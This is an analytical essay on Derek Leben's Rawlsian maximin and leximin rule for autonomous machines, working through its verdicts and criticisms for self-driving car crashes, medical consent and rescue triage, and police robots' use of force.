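# Derek Leben's moral algorithm applied to vehicles, medicine, war and business

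## The decision rule and its first case, self-driving cars

Derek Leben is a philosopher who writes about the ethics of autonomous machines, meaning cars, robots and software that act without a person approving each step. He holds that when every available action will hurt somebody, the machine should choose the action under which the worst-affected person fares best. He took this rule from the political philosopher John Rawls and applied it to cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), to medicine, policing and war in *Ethics for Robots* (2018), and to business in *AI Fairness* (2025). The main rival to Leben's rule is the utilitarian sum rule, under which the machine adds up everyone's gains and losses and chooses the action with the best total.

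### From the original position to maximin

On Leben's view, which he calls Contractarianism, an action is right if self-interested people would agree to it from a fair bargaining position. For that position he uses Rawls's original position, an imagined bargain in which nobody knows which of the affected people they will turn out to be. The bargainers know general facts about human biology, psychology and economics, and what each action would do, but not their own age, religion or place in the outcome. Any of them could be the person who ends up worst off, so Leben argues that self-interest makes each of them look after that person.

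The bargainers negotiate over primary goods, which everyone needs whatever their aims. These are chiefly life, health, opportunity and essential resources. Televisions don't count, because a bargainer might turn out to be someone who has no use for one. The restriction also means Leben doesn't have to compare one person's pleasure at the opera with another's at a video game, a problem that has long troubled utilitarians.

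The bargainers compare changes in these goods and ignore final levels. Leben illustrates this with six people whose health he scores from 0 to 100. One starts at 90 and the other five at 5. The first action brings everyone to 30, while the second raises the healthy person to 99 and the rest to 10. Leben's rule picks the second because everyone gains at least 5 points, whereas under the first the healthy person loses 60. Comparing final levels would favor the first, since the worst-off would end at 30 rather than 10. The sum rule also picks the first, which adds 65 points in total, while the second adds 34 (the book prints 16, an error that doesn't change the ranking). Leben's rule therefore protects even people who started with more from losses, which departs from the popular picture of Rawls as a philosopher who wants to make people more equal.

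The last step is maximin, the rule that selects the action whose lowest individual outcome is highest. If one action gives four people payoffs of (5, 2, 9, 8) and another gives them (4, 6, 5, 3), the totals are 24 and 18, so the sum rule selects the first. The lowest payoffs are 2 and 3, so maximin selects the second. Leben calls the whole procedure an ethics engine, modeled on a chess engine. It lists the people affected, predicts the outcomes, measures the changes, lets people's stated preferences override the defaults when there is time to ask, and applies maximin.

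The economist John Harsanyi objected in the 1970s that rational bargainers would maximise expected value instead. Suppose six people can have either 10 units each, or 120 units for one of them and nothing for the rest. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six should value the first offer at 10 and the second at 20, and so choose the second. Bargainers who reason this way end up with the sum rule. Leben accepts the decision theory but argues that the bargainers lack the probabilities it requires. Behind what he calls a "thick" veil of ignorance, they know that somebody gets nothing but not whether that is five people or five million, so they can't calculate their chances. His argument depends heavily on this stipulation, since he concedes that bargainers who knew how many people were affected would arrive at a kind of utilitarianism. His independent reason for preferring maximin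 is that it produces cooperation in games between self-interested players where the sum rule does not, and he thinks the purpose of morality is to produce cooperation.

### Ties, and a change of mind

Maximin gives no way to choose between two actions that share the same worst outcome, as in the trolley problem, the most famous case in the field. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, so the worst outcome is death either way.

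According to the book, the 2017 paper handled ties by removing every value tied for lowest and comparing the rest. If one action kills one person and the other kills five, only unharmed people remain on both sides, so the machine chooses at random. In the book, Leben calls this procedure Maximin+ and abandons it for leximin, which removes one tied lowest value from each action, compares the next lowest, and chooses at random only if all the values are tied. In the same example, leximin removes one death from each side, which leaves four deaths on one side and none on the other, so the machine spares the five.

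A smaller example shows why Leben moved from Maximin+ to Leximin. The distribution (1, 2, 2) is a Pareto improvement on (1, 1, 2), since the second person does better and nobody does worse. Maximin+ removes the single 1 from the first distribution and both 1s from the second. The lowest remaining payoff in each is 2, so it removes the 2s as well and the choice is made by coin toss. Leximin removes only one 1 from each, compares (2, 2) with (1, 2), and chooses the first. Leben proves in a note that Leximin always chooses the Pareto improvement, because when both sets of payoffs are ordered from lowest to highest, the improved set is higher in at least one position and lower in none.

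The repair works, but it fits badly with the answer to Harsanyi. A bargainer who cannot know how many people hold each position cannot tell (1, 2, 2) from (1, 1, 2), because in both cases some people get 1 and some get 2. Leben replies that numbers matter only between equal losses. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's idea that a person can complain that her life has gone uncounted if her loss adds nothing to other people's identical losses. That seems right as ethics, but it still requires information about numbers, which the thick veil was supposed to hide.

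### The Clearwater crash and the risk-of-harm value

On October 5, 2008, a car in Clearwater, Florida, hit a pool of standing water in a sudden rainstorm, skidded into a bus shelter and killed a 72-year-old man who was waiting out the rain. Nobody suggested that the driver was speeding or drunk. Leben opens his chapter on cars with this crash because a computer might have done better. Even with the brakes useless, it might have kept enough steering to swerve. Swerving on a wet road is dangerous for the driver, but she had a seat belt and airbags, and Leben puts her risk below the man's. He only asks whether the car should have swerved, but under his rule, given those risks, it should have.

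Carmakers have sometimes favored the people in the car instead. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz safety manager, Christoph von Hugo, told *Car and Driver* that if the car can be certain of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car." Within days, news outlets ran headlines about Mercedes running over children.

To apply any rule, a car needs numbers. Leben proposes a risk-of-harm value, or h-value, for each person on each path the car could take. It runs from 0 to 1 and represents the person's chance of dying in that collision, which he uses as a proxy for serious injury in general. Five things determine it:

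- how fast the two objects are closing on each other
- the angle of impact
- how much protection the person has, as a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone inside a vehicle
- the person's age
- the person's size

Databases of past crashes would link these inputs to deaths, and where the sensors can't establish age or size, the car uses an average. The planner combines this estimate of the risk of death in a collision with a separate estimate of how likely the collision is. Because higher numbers are now worse, maximin means choosing the path whose highest risk is lowest.

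Leben gives an example of a path that hits a cyclist, with a 10 percent risk to the car's passenger and an 80 percent risk to the cyclist. Suppose, as an invented alternative, that the only other path hits a car carrying three people, and that those three and the passenger each face a 40 percent risk.

| Path | Individual risks | Total | Highest | Passenger's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the cyclist | 10, 80 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
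| Hit the occupied car | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 160 | 40 | 40 |

Under the sum rule, or a rule that protects only the passenger, the self-driving car hits the cyclist. Under leximin, it hits the other car. The number of people affected counts for little under leximin when their losses are unequal. If the other car were a bus carrying forty people, each with a 40 percent risk of death, leximin would still require hitting the bus, although the expected number of deaths would be 16 rather than 0.9.

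For self-driving cars, Leben suggests building the rule into a potential field, a standard technique in robot navigation. The planner treats the map as a landscape with a hollow at the destination and a hill at every obstacle, and the car rolls downhill. Leben would set the height of each hill to the worst risk-of-harm value a collision there would produce, so the car would give a cyclist more room than a wall without ever facing a dilemma. He admits that a deep enough hollow can cancel out a hill, which would let a strong goal override a moral obligation, and he accepts that consequence.

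### An untested prediction

Leben predicts that over millions of interactions a car using the sum rule would have fewer collisions in total, while a car using his rule might have fewer fatal ones and less of the worst damage. He says we can find out by simulating both.

Nobody seems to have run exactly that simulation. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) came closest in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner scores each possible path with a weighted mix of three terms: the average risk to all road users, the inequality of those risks, and a maximin term, credited to Rawls, for the greatest harm anyone could suffer. They ran it through 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The mixed planner left its own car at about the same risk as the selfish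 one and exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. But in the simulated accidents, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about equal under these two planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of accidents.

Since all the principles carried equal weight, the result doesn't show what the maximin term contributed. The term also differs from Leben's rule because it measures how bad a collision would be, regardless of its probability. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving system by trial and error on real traffic data, with a risk cost that follows Geisslinger and colleagues' formulation, so it has the same limitation. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) compares two pure rules, but they are a utilitarian rule and a deontological one that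 always steers into a barrier. Geisslinger and colleagues published their code, so someone could run it with all the weight on the average and then with all of it on a corrected maximin term.

Part of the answer doesn't require a simulation. The sum rule adds up each person's chance of dying, and the total is the expected number of deaths. In any single choice, then, if the estimates are accurate, no rule can produce fewer expected deaths than the sum rule. In the cyclist example, leximin accepts 1.6 expected deaths when 0.9 was possible. But Leben's prediction is about fatal collisions, and a crash that kills four people counts as one. If the four people who each face a 40 percent risk would all live or all die together, hitting the car is fatal 40 percent of the time and hitting the cyclist at least 80 percent. If the deaths are independent, the figures are 87 and 82 percent. So there could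 be fewer fatal crashes, as Leben predicts, while more people die.

### Which facts about people count

An ethics engine can use a fact about a person, Leben says, only if it affects that person's primary goods. Age, size and where someone is standing alter their chance of surviving a crash. Religion, race, occupation, class and sexual orientation don't, and he wants the machine to have no access to them. His further reason is respect: using someone's social group to predict or rank them treats them as an interchangeable member of it. (Fairness between groups becomes a harder problem when the machine is choosing whom to hire.)

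He therefore objects to the Moral Machine, an online game that MIT researchers launched in 2016. Players decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill, and the characters included homeless people, criminals, athletes, doctors and executives. Leben thinks the game measured prejudice rather than moral judgment, and he calls it "not only misguided but dangerous." Later evidence partly supports him. The game forced players to choose a side, but *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of the debate, describes a smaller study by the psychologists Bigman and Gray that let people refuse to favour either side. The share who would save the person of higher status fell from 79.7 percent to 12.7 percent.

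The same study also bears on the tie rule, though less favorably for Leben. Two legal scholars cited it as showing that 81.6 percent of people still want to save the larger group when equal treatment is an option. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and thinks they reversed the figures, with 81.6 percent preferring equal treatment and 17.9 percent preferring to save more lives. If he's right, most respondents wanted something closer to the even-handedness Leben abandoned than to leximin. This would not trouble Leben much, because he doesn't think polls settle ethics.

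Leben uses age in the risk-of-harm value only to estimate survival. In a note, he says the original position could also justify weighting survival by the years of healthy life a person has left, though he calls this "skating on thin ice" for a follower of Rawls. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving prohibits weighing lives by personal characteristics when harm to someone is unavoidable, and Geisslinger and colleagues left age out of their harm estimates.

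Jesse Kirkpatrick raised a different complaint in *Slate* in 2016. He argued that a car programmed to minimise harm would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, which would punish the responsible rider and give people a reason not to wear helmets. The complaint applies to the sum rule as much as to leximin. Leben answers the worry about incentives convincingly, pointing out that a rider is vastly more likely to have an ordinary crash, in which a helmet helps, than to be one of two riders a car must choose between. His answer on fairness is weaker. He says that the program doesn't aim at anyone, and that if people would choose leximin from the original position, its results are fair by definition. But whether they would choose it is in dispute, and a bargainer who might turn out to be the careful rider has a reason to hesitate. Leben's rule has no term for fault that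 could reflect this reason, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues' framework includes a principle that gives less weight to the risks of road users who caused the danger.

### Keeling's critique

The most direct attack on the 2017 paper is the philosopher Geoff Keeling's *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), which questions whether Leben's bargainers are in the same position as Rawls's. Rawls's bargainers divide up primary goods, while Leben's choose between gambles that give them different chances of survival. Survival is plainly a primary good, but it is not obvious that a chance of survival is one. Leximin doesn't answer this objection, because it changes how the rule breaks ties, not the payoffs.

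Keeling also draws on the Archimedean property, an assumption of standard expected utility theory. Roughly, if one prize is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst, with a small enough chance of the worst, is better than getting the middle one for certain. People accept such gambles when they cross a road to buy something they don't need. Leben's rule conflicts with the property. In an invented example, one action gives a million people a 99 percent chance of survival and one person a 1 percent chance, while another gives all of them a 2 percent chance. A bargainer who thinks she is equally likely to be any of them should choose the first. Maximin selects the second, and so does leximin, since the worst outcomes aren't tied. Leben's only defence is the thick veil, behind which she can't consider how likely she is to be the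 unlucky one.

The new rule looks like an improvement in the coin-toss case. Keeling had already used the name leximin for the 2017 procedure, and he noted that leximin with full information about survival chances saves the larger group. In the book, Leben now agrees that the five should live. But this concession applies only to exact ties, which almost never occur in real estimates. If one person would face a 99 percent risk of death if hit, and five others would each face 98 percent, leximin hits the five. A car could round its estimates until they tied, but then who dies would depend on the number of decimal places.

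*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog summary of Leben's paper, works through a case that shows the problem. A car can brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each a 5 percent chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger a 1 percent chance. Everyone starts at 99 percent. Under the rule the car brakes, because the worst-off person then has a 5 percent chance instead of 1 percent. Compared with swerving, this gives up about 2.8 expected lives to spare the passenger a loss four percentage points larger than each pedestrian's. Leximin gives the same result. According to the summary, Leben replies that the result looks less strange from behind a thick veil of ignorance, and that any rule followed consistently will sometimes conflict with intuition. The second point is true of every rule, so it doesn't support this one in particular.

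### Whether engineers face such choices

Engineers often told Leben that self-driving cars would never face a dilemma, which would make the decision rule matter little. He replies that Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2014 and had around 30,000 fatal crashes, so cars ten times safer would still have 3,000 a year. That figure is an upper limit on fatal dilemmas because it covers every fatal crash, and Leben grants that data on how often a driver must choose between victims is hard to find. His better argument is that a car constantly ranks possible collisions as it brakes and steers, and that even a slight bias toward hitting a wall or a bus adds up over billions of trips.

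Recent writers still disagree about whether self-driving cars will face trolley problems. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, doubts that any real car will ever have to solve one. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) argues that every imminent collision is in some form a trolley problem, and proposes training cars on human moral preferences, in a utilitarian and a Kantian version. Leben had warned against having machines learn ethics from human judgments because they would learn human prejudices too.

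Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz and wrote his review as a doctoral student, raises the most practical difficulty, which is that current sensors can't reliably detect age and can't always tell how many people are present. Not knowing the number of people is a bigger problem for the sum rule than for leximin, which needs it only to break ties. Hölzer concludes that a car should brake by default and swerve only when it can foresee the result. The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping similarly permits an evasive manoeuvre only if, among other conditions, the manoeuvre causes no collision with another road user. If the cyclist in the earlier example were straight ahead, leximin would require swerving into the occupied car and the regulation would forbid it. Braking by default is a sensible policy on a dry road, but it would not have helped the man in the Clearwater bus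 shelter.

Engineers have also studied how cars share everyday risk, which Li and Okhrin think the focus on rare dilemmas obscures. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 scenarios in which a car minimised its own risk, other people's risk, or an average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The paper also reports a criticism that the principles in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner can conflict in some situations, as the sum rule and maximin do over the cyclist. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner avoids that conflict by leaving out maximin and averaging risks across road users, which makes it a version of the sum rule.

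## Healthcare and rescue robots

Unlike a self-driving car about to crash, a robot nurse usually has time to ask people what they prefer. Most of Leben's medical cases therefore depend on the consent update, the step at which a person's stated preference replaces the machine's default estimate of what is good for them. He has in mind "carebots" that would live with elderly people and eventually diagnose and treat them. He writes that perhaps 30,000 people a year die alone in Japan, and that if robots could carry lifesaving equipment, we might have an obligation to try to build them.

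### The consent update

By default, the ethics engine values all of a person's primary goods equally, and above anything else she might want. Without the consent update, a shop robot would refuse to sell cigarettes. When the robot can't ask, and helping a person in one way means harming her in another, Leben applies maximin within that person's life, so the robot picks the action whose worst loss in any category is smallest. A robot may therefore restrict someone's movement to save her life, or injure her slightly to free her from a kidnapper.

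Leben makes two exceptions to the need for consent. Changing the sheets, emptying a bedpan or filtering the water does not leave the patient worse off, so the robot can go ahead unless she objects. In an emergency, when there is no time to ask or the patient is unconscious, the robot does whatever is best for her health. The robot has to wait for her answer before giving any other treatment, even the urgent removal of an appendix.

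Leben tests this on the case of Mary Northern, a 72-year-old who lived alone in Nashville and developed gangrene in both feet in the winter of 1978. Time magazine reported that police took her from an unheated house to hospital against her will. Her surgeons wanted to amputate, but she refused. The Tennessee Court of Appeals, in *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (1978), put her chance of survival at 5 to 10 percent without surgery and about 50 percent with it, and she would never walk again in either case.

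Northern was lucid on other subjects and didn't want to die. But a psychiatrist reported that she thought her feet were black from soot or dirt, and when the judges visited her in intensive care, she looked at her feet and would not accept that the flesh was dead. One judge asked whether she would rather die than lose her feet, and she answered "possibly." The court said that it would have honored a refusal from someone who understood the facts, however unreasonable it seemed to others. Since she didn't understand them, it authorized a state official to consent for her, but only once two doctors certified that she needed the operation immediately. The Tennessee Supreme Court, in *Northern v. State of Tennessee, Department of Human Services* (1978), let the order stand and agreed that the case depended on whether she could understand the decision. The surgeons never operated, because complications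 had made surgery more dangerous. She died on May 1 of a blood clot from the gangrenous tissue.

Leben's robot would explain the diagnosis to Northern and recommend amputation. If she couldn't respond, the robot would call an ambulance, and if the ambulance couldn't arrive in time, the robot might operate. If she told it not to call anyone, it would do nothing. Leben admits that this may sound "extremely counterintuitive" but thinks that overriding patients has counterintuitive results too.

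Leben borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman. A man named Bill says he is going to New York for a meeting his career depends on, but he starts to board the train to Boston. The platform is too noisy for him to hear a warning, and when someone grabs him he shouts at them to let go. Leben says a robot must let him board, because dragging him away would restrict his mobility, a primary good, for the sake of reaching New York, which is only a secondary one. This classification seems strange, since opportunity is also on Leben's list of primary goods, and Bill may lose far more of it by missing the meeting than by being pulled across a platform. Bill has also said where he wants to go, and he doesn't take that back by shouting.

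Goldman may not agree with Leben about Bill. According to *Reading SAL*, Rorty's (2009) course notes on Goldman's paper, Goldman accepts paternalism when only ignorance, fear or some other plainly irrational motive keeps people from doing what they would themselves choose, and harm will result. Bill and Northern both seem to fit that description. Goldman mainly objected to doctors who assume that every patient puts health and long life first.

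The case of a refused blood transfusion supports Leben much better. A woman in an emergency room says a transfusion is against her religion and she would rather die. Once she is unconscious, her doctor could secretly give her the blood and later tell her that prayer had saved her. Leben thinks the doctor must not do this. Nothing suggests that she misunderstood her choice, and she made it before she passed out, so the doctor isn't guessing at her wishes. A concurring judge in Northern's case cited a similar Illinois ruling about a woman who reached hospital disoriented but had repeatedly refused transfusions on religious grounds.

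A utilitarian could favor the secret transfusion if the woman would go on to live many good years and never find out. Most utilitarians value consent because respecting it tends to make people better off, and here it wouldn't. When an action affects only one person, the total and the minimum are the same number, so the sum rule and maximin lead to the same choice if they start from the same values. Leben disagrees with the utilitarian because he lets the patient set those values, even when her choice is bad for her by every outside measure. A utilitarian who defines well-being as getting what one prefers would often agree with him.

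### Who is competent to refuse

In chapter 5, Leben follows the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock, who argued in 1989 that the test of a patient's competence should become stricter as she has more to lose. His robot checks that nobody is forcing her, that she isn't a child, drunk or cognitively impaired, and that she knows enough about the decision. Someone buying cigarettes might have to answer a true-or-false question about lung disease. Someone who wants a robot to tattoo a spider across his whole face might have to take a blood test, go through a waiting period and complete a course on how often people have tattoos removed. The test is strictest for patients who refuse lifesaving treatment.

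In chapter 7, Leben says that a medical robot should treat patients as incompetent only if they are unconscious or otherwise unable to respond, and should obey everyone else. This lenient test conflicts with the strict one. Northern fails the strict test because she didn't know that her feet were dead, but she passes the lenient one. Taken literally, the lenient test would also count a delirious patient as competent, or a six-year-old who doesn't want an injection. The chapter's summary then goes back to requiring competence, by a standard that depends on how severe the outcome is.

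The strict test fits better with Leben's own view that consent matters because it shows what a person prefers. Northern's refusal showed very little about her preferences, since she wanted both to live and to keep her feet and had never chosen between them. The standard objection to a sliding scale is that doctors can abuse it. Refusing treatment is often riskier than accepting it, so the same patient can be competent to accept treatment but incompetent to refuse it, and a doctor can disqualify anyone who disagrees with him. The Tennessee Court of Appeals mostly avoided this problem. It found Northern unable either to consent or to refuse, and the concurring judge wrote that she only had to recognise the state of her feet and the fact that her doctors were telling her she needed surgery, so she could still believe they were wrong.

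Leben prefers the lenient test for robots because even doctors, psychiatrists and judges struggle to assess competence, and he doubts that anyone could build a machine to do it. His worry is reasonable. Northern's court-appointed guardian described her as coherent, intelligent and of sound mind, and if thousands of robots could overrule anyone they classed as confused, a single software error could harm many people. But Leben is wrong to conclude that maximin recommends obeying the patient because it is the safe policy. A patient whom the robot wrongly obeys will probably die, while one whom it wrongly overrides may survive without the feet she wanted to keep. Someone who would rather die than lose her feet might find survival worse, but Northern had not said that this was her preference. On the court's figures, Leben's default values would favor the operation, though he doesn't make this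 calculation.

Leben's doubts about machines are also out of date. The care robots in the book could detect falls, lift patients or remind them to take their pills, and its most advanced surgical robot had stitched a pig's intestine. In 2026 a general-purpose language model can explain a diagnosis in plain words, in most languages, and ask questions to check whether the patient has understood, which is much of what a competence assessment involves. A robot that could safely amputate a foot in someone's home is still hypothetical. It would be sensible for the machine to explain the diagnosis to Northern, detect that she mistakes the gangrene for dirt, and call a human doctor even if she objects. Leben's robot would not make that call, although it would intrude on her far less than surgery.

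A robot that informs patients can also influence their decisions. Leben gives the example of a college football player who is told either that he has a 14 percent chance of developing Alzheimer's disease if he turns professional, or that he has an 86 percent chance of avoiding it. The wording could change his decision, and the robot would then follow a preference it had helped to create. Leben says he has no easy answer to this problem, for robots or for doctors.

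### Whom to rescue first

Consent rarely determines whom a robot should rescue, because almost everyone wants to be saved. Leben works through four cases, scoring each person by how many percentage points of survival chance they lose if the robot helps the others first. The last column shows the sum rule's verdicts, calculated from his figures.

| Who needs rescue | Loss if A waits | Loss if B waits | Leximin saves | Sum rule saves |
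|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person (A), one other (B) | 99 | 99 | Either, by lot | Either |
| One person (A), two others (B) | 99 | 99 each | B | B |
| One sick person (A), two healthy people (B) | 80 | 50 each | A | B |
| One sick person (A), two healthy people (B), when those left behind almost certainly die | 30 | 99 each | B | B |

Leximin and the sum rule disagree only when the sick person stands to lose 80 and the two healthy people 50 each. Leximin favors saving the sick person, because 80 is more than 50, while the sum rule favors saving the healthy pair, because together they would lose 100. Leben's everyday example of leximin is a lifeguard who goes first to the person who can't swim, because a good swimmer can tread water for a while. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, agree that helping the sickest first makes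 sense when the shortage is temporary and rescuers can come back for the rest, but they reject it when the shortage lasts.

In the last case both rules save the healthy pair, so it doesn't show how extreme leximin can be. Suppose instead that one healthy person would lose 99 points and a hundred sick people would lose 30 each. If the robot saves the healthy person, the sick lose 3,000 points in total. All hundred die, and about 30 of them would have lived if the robot had rescued them. If it saves the sick, the expected loss is about one life. The sum rule saves the hundred. Leximin saves the one, because a loss of 99 points is worse than any sick person's loss of 30, and it would do the same if there were a million sick people. These numbers are invented, but Leben accepts the principle. He writes that it is better to let "many (and potentially indefinite numbers of) sick people" die than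 to lose someone younger and healthier.

This happens because his rule measures loss from the prior state. If everyone left behind will die, each person loses the chance of survival they started with. The healthiest person started with the highest chance and so loses the most, which means the rule protects that person even though it was designed to protect the worst-off.

If the robot applied leximin to final levels, it would save the hundred sick people. Anyone left behind has no chance of survival, so the lowest value is zero whichever group the robot chooses. After removing one zero from each side, saving the healthy person still leaves ninety-nine people at zero, while saving the sick leaves nobody below 30.

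Leben defends measuring changes by arguing that people in the original position would care about what they stand to gain or lose. This works well in a choice between two individuals, since it stops a robot from using its only rescue on someone it can barely help. But it also requires choosing a starting point from which to measure the change. Once a hospital has flooded, everyone trapped inside already has a poor chance of survival, and leaving them there lowers it only a little further. To get losses of 99 and 30, Leben has to set the starting point after the patients fell ill but before the disaster. He doesn't explain why an illness should lower a person's claim to rescue when a flood does not.

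It is doubtful that comparing people's losses in this way is still Rawlsian. Rawls was concerned with how much the least advantaged end up with, so a bad starting position strengthens a person's claim, whereas in Leben's extreme rescue cases it weakens the claim. The thick veil of ignorance doesn't justify this change, because it hides how many people are sick but gives a bargainer no reason to consider her losses instead of her final chance of living. Persad and colleagues add that Rawls thought principles should be strictly ranked for the basic institutions of a society, but not for distributing particular resources. Although leximin ranks people's losses rather than principles, this is still a reason to doubt that a rule for designing institutions will also work for evacuating a hospital.

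### Weighting by remaining years

Leben hesitantly raises the possibility of counting the years of healthy life a person has left, which would change who has the most to lose. In his example, one person has a 50 percent chance of survival and 30 healthy years ahead, while another has an 80 percent chance and 5 years. Multiplying chance by years gives 15 for the first person and 4 for the second, so the first has more to lose despite the lower chance of survival.

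This weighting would help some of the sick people who would go without help under his rescue rule. In another invented example, a sick child with a 30 percent chance of survival and 70 years ahead would stand to lose 21 years, while a healthy 80-year-old with a 99 percent chance and 8 years ahead would lose about 8. But the weighting would count against disabled people, because he has in mind quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. On the British scale that Persad and colleagues describe, ten years with moderately impaired mobility are worth 8.5 years in perfect health. They object that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year of life as much as anybody else does. Leben expects public outrage at the idea and worries that it comes too close to ranking people by social value.

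### Memorial Medical Center

Leben's real example is Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Floodwater surrounded the hospital, the power failed and the temperature passed 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Drawing on the journalist Sheri Fink's book *Five Days at Memorial*, he describes how the staff evacuated the sickest patients first, then started to reverse the order when they realised that healthy people might die as a result. A senior doctor put patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last and later explained that they had the "least to lose," which is also the reasoning behind Leben's rule.

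He thinks leximin supports the reversal if the emergency was as extreme as the staff believed, which people still dispute. A robot would face the same uncertainty, and its decision could depend on a single forecast. In the example of the sick person who stands to lose 80 points and the two healthy people who can wait, leximin saves the sick person until the healthy people's expected loss passes 80 points each. The sum rule switches to saving the healthy people once their expected loss passes 40 points each.

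The do-not-resuscitate orders were a poor guide to who should leave last. Under such an order, staff don't try to restart a patient's heart if it stops. The order doesn't mean that the patient is close to death or willing to stay behind in a flood. Leben doesn't discuss this, but a robot that followed his consent update should treat the order only as a refusal of resuscitation.

Fink also reported that doctors hastened the deaths of some low-priority patients with morphine and a sedative. Police arrested one doctor, but a grand jury declined to indict her. Leben says his rule would never permit involuntary euthanasia, because a robot needs a patient's consent before it trades one of her goods for another. This requirement doesn't protect her from being left behind, though, because saying she wants to live only confirms the value the robot had already put on her life, and her loss is still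 30. The robot may not give her a fatal injection to spare her days of heat and thirst, but it may leave her in the building. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, but leximin doesn't distinguish between them, so Leben's rule depends on the consent update to do so.

Leben also says that Persad and his co-authors endorse saving the healthiest, but that description is only partly right. They do hold that a large benefit to a better-off person can outweigh a slight benefit to a worse-off one. But they most favor people between roughly 15 and 40, mainly because the young have had the least life so far, and in their system having had less of something valuable gives a person a stronger claim. They also consider a patient's prognosis and the number of lives at stake, use lotteries between roughly equal candidates, and in public health emergencies give some priority to people whose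 work saves others.

Other things being equal, Persad and colleagues would always save five people over one. They are less sure whether to save one 20-year-old with 60 years ahead or three 70-year-olds with ten years each, and they never suggest that one healthy person could outweigh an unlimited number of sick ones. Critics have since argued that their system discriminates against children and gives too little guidance in central cases. The lack of guidance matters more for a robot. Persad and colleagues call their system "not an algorithm, but a framework," and someone would have to decide how much weight each principle gets before a machine could use it.

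## Police robots and autonomous weapons

Police and military robots have to decide how much force to use against someone who is attacking another person. Leben begins with a thought experiment in which a bulletproof robot, armed with at most a taser, stands in every room and on every street corner. It activates when somebody shouts for help, and it overpowers anyone who is harming another person's health, opportunity or essential resources. It doesn't enforce local laws, such as those against littering.

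### Force against an attacker

In Leben's worked example, a robber is beating the victim. The first two columns of figures come from Leben, and the last two are derived from them.

| Action | Victim | Attacker | Lowest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −70 | 0 | −70 | −70 |
| Restrain the attacker | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Kill the attacker | 0 | −99 | −99 | −99 |

Leximin restrains the attacker. So does the sum rule, since only one person loses under each action.

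The two rules can lead to different choices if the attacker gains from the crime. Leben sets this gain at zero but points out that no gain, however large, would change leximin's choice. Under the sum rule, a gain of more than 60 points would make it right to let the robbery go on. A robber is unlikely to gain that much, but the sum rule can go wrong even when the attackers gain nothing, if there are enough of them. Suppose eight people are beating one victim, and each would lose 10 points if restrained. Their total loss of 80 points would exceed the victim's loss of 70, so the sum rule would let the beating continue, while leximin would require restraining all eight. Leben doesn't give this example, but it supports his rule better than the one he chose.

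Leben justifies force by the harm it prevents, and gives no weight to what the attacker deserves. He argues that, from the original position, the only reason to make one person worse off is to leave the worst-off person better off than she would otherwise have been. He thinks the wish for retribution is strong but unreliable, and illustrates it with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers another a share of $10 and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Most of his students refuse an offer of $1, even though they will never play again. In repeated games, refusing a low offer benefits the player because it teaches others to make fair offers. Leben would rather aim at that deterrent effect directly.

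He applies the same reasoning to courts. Judges can't establish whether a rapist deserves six years in prison or twelve, he says, but how long a sentence must be to deter is a statistical question that data could answer. (The chapter's summary says that Contractarianism favors "a retribution theory." This must be a slip, since the same sentence describes using the least force needed to deter or restrain, and both the argument and the glossary support deterrence.)

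### When only lethal force will work

A strong, bulletproof robot could usually restrain an attacker. Leben doesn't work out what it should do when it can't, but he does say the attacker must end up no worse off than the victim would have been. The verdicts below are calculated from his rule, with each death scored as −99.

| If the robot does nothing | To stop it, the robot must kill | Leximin | Sum rule |
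|---|---|---|---|
| One victim loses 70 | One attacker | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| One victim dies | One attacker | Decide by lot | Either |
| Five victims lose 70 each | One attacker | Do nothing | Kill |
| One victim dies | Two attackers | Do nothing | Do nothing |

When one person is about to murder another, the robot in effect chooses at random which of them to save. As in the car cases, it does this only when their risks are exactly equal. If the victim is even slightly more likely to survive the attack than the attacker is to survive the robot's shot, the robot does not intervene. It also does not intervene when an attacker is seriously injuring five people, or five hundred, because no single injury is as bad as the attacker's death.

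These verdicts conflict with a common view in the ethics of self-defence, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan has developed in detail for war. On this view, someone responsible for an unjust threat becomes liable to defensive harm, meaning that he loses his usual claim not to be harmed. A defender may kill one such attacker, or even two, to save one innocent person, as long as the force is necessary and proportionate to the threat.

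Leben's rule doesn't account for liability. He borrows John Locke's definition of a criminal as someone who violates other people's natural rights, but uses it only to decide when the robot should step in. After that, the attacker's losses count as much as anyone's. Suppose the robot could stop the robbery either by handcuffing the attacker, who would lose 10 points, or by shoving a bystander into his path, in which case she would lose 8. Under both leximin and the sum rule, the robot should shove the bystander. Leben says elsewhere that a robot may restrain people only if they are an active threat, which would protect her. But that condition doesn't follow from leximin, and it looks a lot like a liability requirement.

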